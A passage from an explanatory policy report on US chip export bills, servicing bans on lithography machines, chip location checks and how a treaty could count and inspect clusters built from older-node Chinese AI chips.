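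For 14nm chips, restrictions on servicing chipmaking machines matter more than restrictions on selling them, because SMIC already has the machines. CXMT and YMTC have also stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A sales ban only limits growth, but a servicing ban could reduce output at existing factories. American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that both companies keep full-time staff at customers' factories, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without that staff. IO+ forecasts a milder effect, with yields falling after 12 to 18 months.

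ChinaTalk doubts that production would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors, so factories could hire them directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines need new lasers periodically, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether the bill would let laser makers keep supplying them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply them instead.

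14nm production would probably survive poor maintenance longer than 7nm production. It needs fewer exposures per wafer and tolerates larger alignment errors between them, so a machine that no longer works well enough for 7nm may still make good 14nm chips. A servicing ban could therefore reduce China's total chip output while increasing its interest in designs like the DF1000.

### Why older equipment is a broad target

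Chipmakers use immersion lithography machines for the finest layers of chips from roughly the 45nm generation onwards, including the 28nm chips in cars, televisions and industrial equipment. The same machine can print 28nm patterns in one exposure and 14nm patterns in several. If regulators restrict only the machines with the most accurate alignment, they can avoid disrupting most ordinary chip production, but a 14nm factory can still buy much of the equipment it needs.

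A measure that disrupts all SMIC factories would mainly affect chips unrelated to AI accelerators. SMIC's planned 14nm capacity of 15,000 wafers a month is about 3% of its total capacity. Adding the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for its more advanced lines in 2026 brings the share to about 15%.

Supporters answer that older factories aren't separate from advanced ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and later move it to advanced production lines. Hua Hong's preparations to make 7nm chips at a 28nm factory suggest that the distinction is weak.

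The cost to allies would be large. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29% in 2025, according to Zhang. ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion a year at the 2025 level, IO+ reports. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over foreign companies unacceptable and prefers to license exports case by case. Its foreign minister said in November that he was working to prevent the bill from passing.

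Congress has since moved some way towards that position. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version now before it requires ASML and others to get US permission to service restricted machines but doesn't ban the work outright. The US could then grant a licence on the condition that the machine stays at the declared factory and makes the declared chips. Maintenance visits, which a complete ban would end, would show whether the owner had complied.

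### Bonding machines and DRAM

The DF1000 depends on hybrid bonding as well as 14nm logic, so a government could restrict the machines that bond wafers. Few companies supply them, and without them the chip loses its main advantage. But flash memory and phone camera sensors also use wafer bonding, and YMTC already has a large stock of the machines. Restrictions might also come too late, because the House text requires agencies to consider whether China makes comparable machines in high volume when deciding which ones to control. Naura's bonder isn't yet enough to show high-volume production, but a few years of sales could be.

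DRAM is the scarcer input. Regulators could revise the HBM definition to clearly cover DRAM wafers meant for bonding to logic, which would stop a South Korean company from supplying them without a licence. They have less influence over CXMT, except through its equipment. Limiting CXMT's growth would also reduce the supply of ordinary memory, which buyers everywhere are short of.

US rules already include one measure to limit such side effects. The December 2024 changes included a licence exception that permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Rule-makers could design a similar exception for phone and laptop memory, but they would need a way to check that the factory didn't switch to making wafers for accelerators.

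### Finished chips and rented computing power

Rules on finished chips can't stop a sale between two Chinese companies, but they affect how much a Chinese company wants a 14nm chip. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. Those could do as much arithmetic as about 1.9 million DF1000s, which is close to the most that SMIC's whole 14nm line could make in a year. It makes little sense for the US to argue with the Netherlands over 14nm machines while allowing the sale of that many H200s. Actual sales may be far smaller, because China has discouraged purchases and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s there.

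The AI OVERWATCH Act would set a firmer limit by banning sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the version first introduced in the House would also give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. The ban would be simple to apply and place little burden on allies, but Nvidia and its competitors would lose sales, and Chinese buyers would have more reason to try domestic chips.

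The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with rented chips, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled hardware if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The November rule attaches its conditions to the chips themselves. It covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers.

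Such rules can work in Malaysia, where operators want more American chips, but they can't prevent a Chinese cloud company from renting out DF1000s in Shanghai. Tang and Tran also expect that tighter control of one channel will move demand into others, such as smuggling, and encourage reliance on domestic hardware.

On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three of the four bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to pass it. The committee votes in the table come from Kasanmascheff and BillTrack50.

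| Bill | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on DF1000s made and used in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Aligns allies' controls on chipmaking machines and their servicing | Passed House committee 36–8; cleared for the defence bill | Could limit production |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months | Passed House committee 42–2; cleared for the defence bill | None directly; may raise demand |
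| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on exported chips | Passed House committee; cleared for the defence bill | None |
| Remote Access Security Act | Allows licensing of remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House; not among the three cleared bills | None |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has also acquired provisions on remote access, so part of the fourth bill's purpose may survive without it.

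### Why location checks don't cover these chips

The Chip Security Act responds to smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to senators in December (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

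A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

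Tang and Tran say the method can currently locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always northern Vietnam from southern China. They value it mainly for showing inspectors which chips have stopped responding or appeared in the wrong country. When they wrote, Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on its Blackwell-class chips, and it can't switch a chip off.

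All of this depends on the chip's maker, which has to build in the key, register it and supply software that responds. US law can require Nvidia to do this because Nvidia needs permission to export. Dongfang Suanxin exports nothing from the United States and has no reason to register its chips with an American server. Other mechanisms inside the chip, such as limits on how many processors can work together or licences that expire, also depend on the maker's cooperation. As Chinese companies replace smuggled Nvidia chips with domestic ones, these mechanisms cover less of China's computing power.

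China could order its own designers to include location checks in their chips, perhaps under a treaty. Other countries would have to trust cryptographic keys from a Chinese factory, which might keep copies of the keys or make extra chips without registering them. Inspectors would also need evidence from outside the chip, such as seals on servers, cameras in data centre halls and measurements of network traffic.

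### Counting older-node chips in an agreement

A treaty could cover chips that export rules can't, because each government would regulate its own companies and let other governments check that it had done so. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

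That limit is very low. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about 19 months to do the computation that went into GPT-3. Converted by TPP, the limit is

$$16 \times 15{,}800 \approx 253{,}000 \text{ TPP}$$

A DF1000 has a claimed TPP of 8,320, so 30 of them stay just below the limit and 31 exceed it. An operator with three eight-chip servers would exceed the limit by adding a fourth. Reaching the limit would take about 660 DeepEyes boxes.

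Both numbers depend on what the makers publish. If the DF1000's figure assumes sparsity, the limit is 61 chips. At the 64 TOPS in Intellifusion's later filing, about 490 boxes would reach the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to test samples themselves. They would also have to agree on which measure to use, since nine DF1000s already have more memory bandwidth than 16 H100s.

Restrictions that include older nodes require inspectors to watch many more factories. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC make nearly all logic chips at 7nm and below. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC also make logic chips at 14nm, and many more companies do at 28nm. Covering stacked designs would add DRAM factories and bonding lines.

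Inspectors could limit their work by tracking wafers. A foundry would declare how many wafers it starts for each design, and inspectors would compare this with the dies that reach packaging companies and the chips that arrive in data centres. The comparison would have to be accurate, because even a 1% diversion from a line making 15,000 wafers a month would be 150 wafers. Given enough memory, those could yield between 780 and 1,740 DF1000s, enough for 25 to 57 clusters at the limit every month. Yields vary by much more than 1% even when nobody diverts wafers, so inspectors would also need to count and destroy the faulty dies.

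### Finding a hidden factory or cluster

Building a secret 14nm factory would be harder than taking wafers from a known one. A full-size line probably draws tens of megawatts continuously and needs very pure water, special gases and a steady supply of masks. But a line making 1,000 wafers a month might use only a few megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, so electricity use alone wouldn't reveal it.

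Equipment records are more promising. Because so few companies make immersion lithography machines, their sales records should show where nearly every one went, and inspectors could visit and compare serial numbers. A missing machine would justify a search. Laser deliveries offer a second check, since a new laser for a machine reported as scrapped would suggest that the machine is still in use. The records become less useful once Chinese companies can make their own lithography machines, and a servicing ban would cut off current information from foreign suppliers much sooner.

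People are another source of evidence about violations. A 14nm factory needs hundreds of engineers with rare skills, and their absence from their old jobs might attract attention. An agreement could protect and reward people who report violations, although a determined government could make reporting very dangerous.

Power measurements can help inspectors find large hidden clusters, but not small ones. If each DF1000 uses 1,000 watts and its share of servers, networking and cooling adds about 800, a 31-chip cluster draws about 56 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets. No satellite or electricity company would notice it. At frontier scale, the older node makes a cluster easier for inspectors to find, because 190,000 such chips need more than 300 megawatts, while an equivalent H100 cluster needs less than half of that.

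Mid-sized sites are the difficult cases. A 5-megawatt site could run about 2,800 DF1000s, which at 25% utilization would perform $10^{25}$ operations in about eleven months. Developers had trained more than 30 models at around that scale by mid-2025, though a frontier model needs far more computation. A factory building with its own electrical transformer could hide such a cluster, although infrared images would show heat from the roof. If the chips were as efficient as Wei claimed in 2025, the same cluster would need only about 2.7 megawatts. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on records of where chips went and use power consumption as a check.

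### Which small devices to leave out

A treaty that counted every device would cover ordinary offices. A laptop with 40 TOPS, Microsoft's 2024 minimum for an "AI PC", has a TPP of 320, so a company with 800 such laptops would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Inspecting such companies would waste time and make the agreement unpopular.

Exempting these devices would do little to weaken the restrictions. DeepEyes boxes probably have network links far too slow for training large models together, and each can hold only a small model. But an exemption based on size alone wouldn't be safe, because a company could make thousands of small cards with fast links and join them into a large machine. About 170 cards with a TPP of 1,500 each would exceed the limit.

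A sensible exemption would require both low performance and slow links, and would end if an owner connected devices to work on one model. Gaming cards are harder to classify. An RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them reach the limit, and people own millions of them. Inspectors could ignore individual cards and look only for large purchases and buildings full of cards.

### Controls on chips, models and access

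Since every hardware rule has gaps, Chatham House recommends combining limits on computing power for training, restrictions on who can use a model and for what, and identity checks for cloud customers. Getting around all three takes more effort than getting around one. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the Trump administration already tried a control on models in 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

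Layered restrictions are most useful against people without state backing. A criminal group with 660 DeepEyes boxes can't train a frontier model, so it has to use someone else's model or rent someone else's chips, and a company can refuse to provide either.

American limits on chips, models and cloud customers are much less useful against a Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on domestic chips, because they don't apply to it. China would have to impose its own limits. Chatham House also acknowledges that layered restrictions leave gaps if each country designs them alone, and that allies hesitate to depend on American systems when Washington changes its policy so often.

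Open-weight models weaken the case further. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can check who uses it or block harmful requests. Eight DF1000s might be able to run DeepSeek's V3.2, if they have enough memory. Those eight chips amount to about 4 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the limit in MIRI's draft, so a cluster limit strict enough to constrain training would still let the owner run a large model without inspection.
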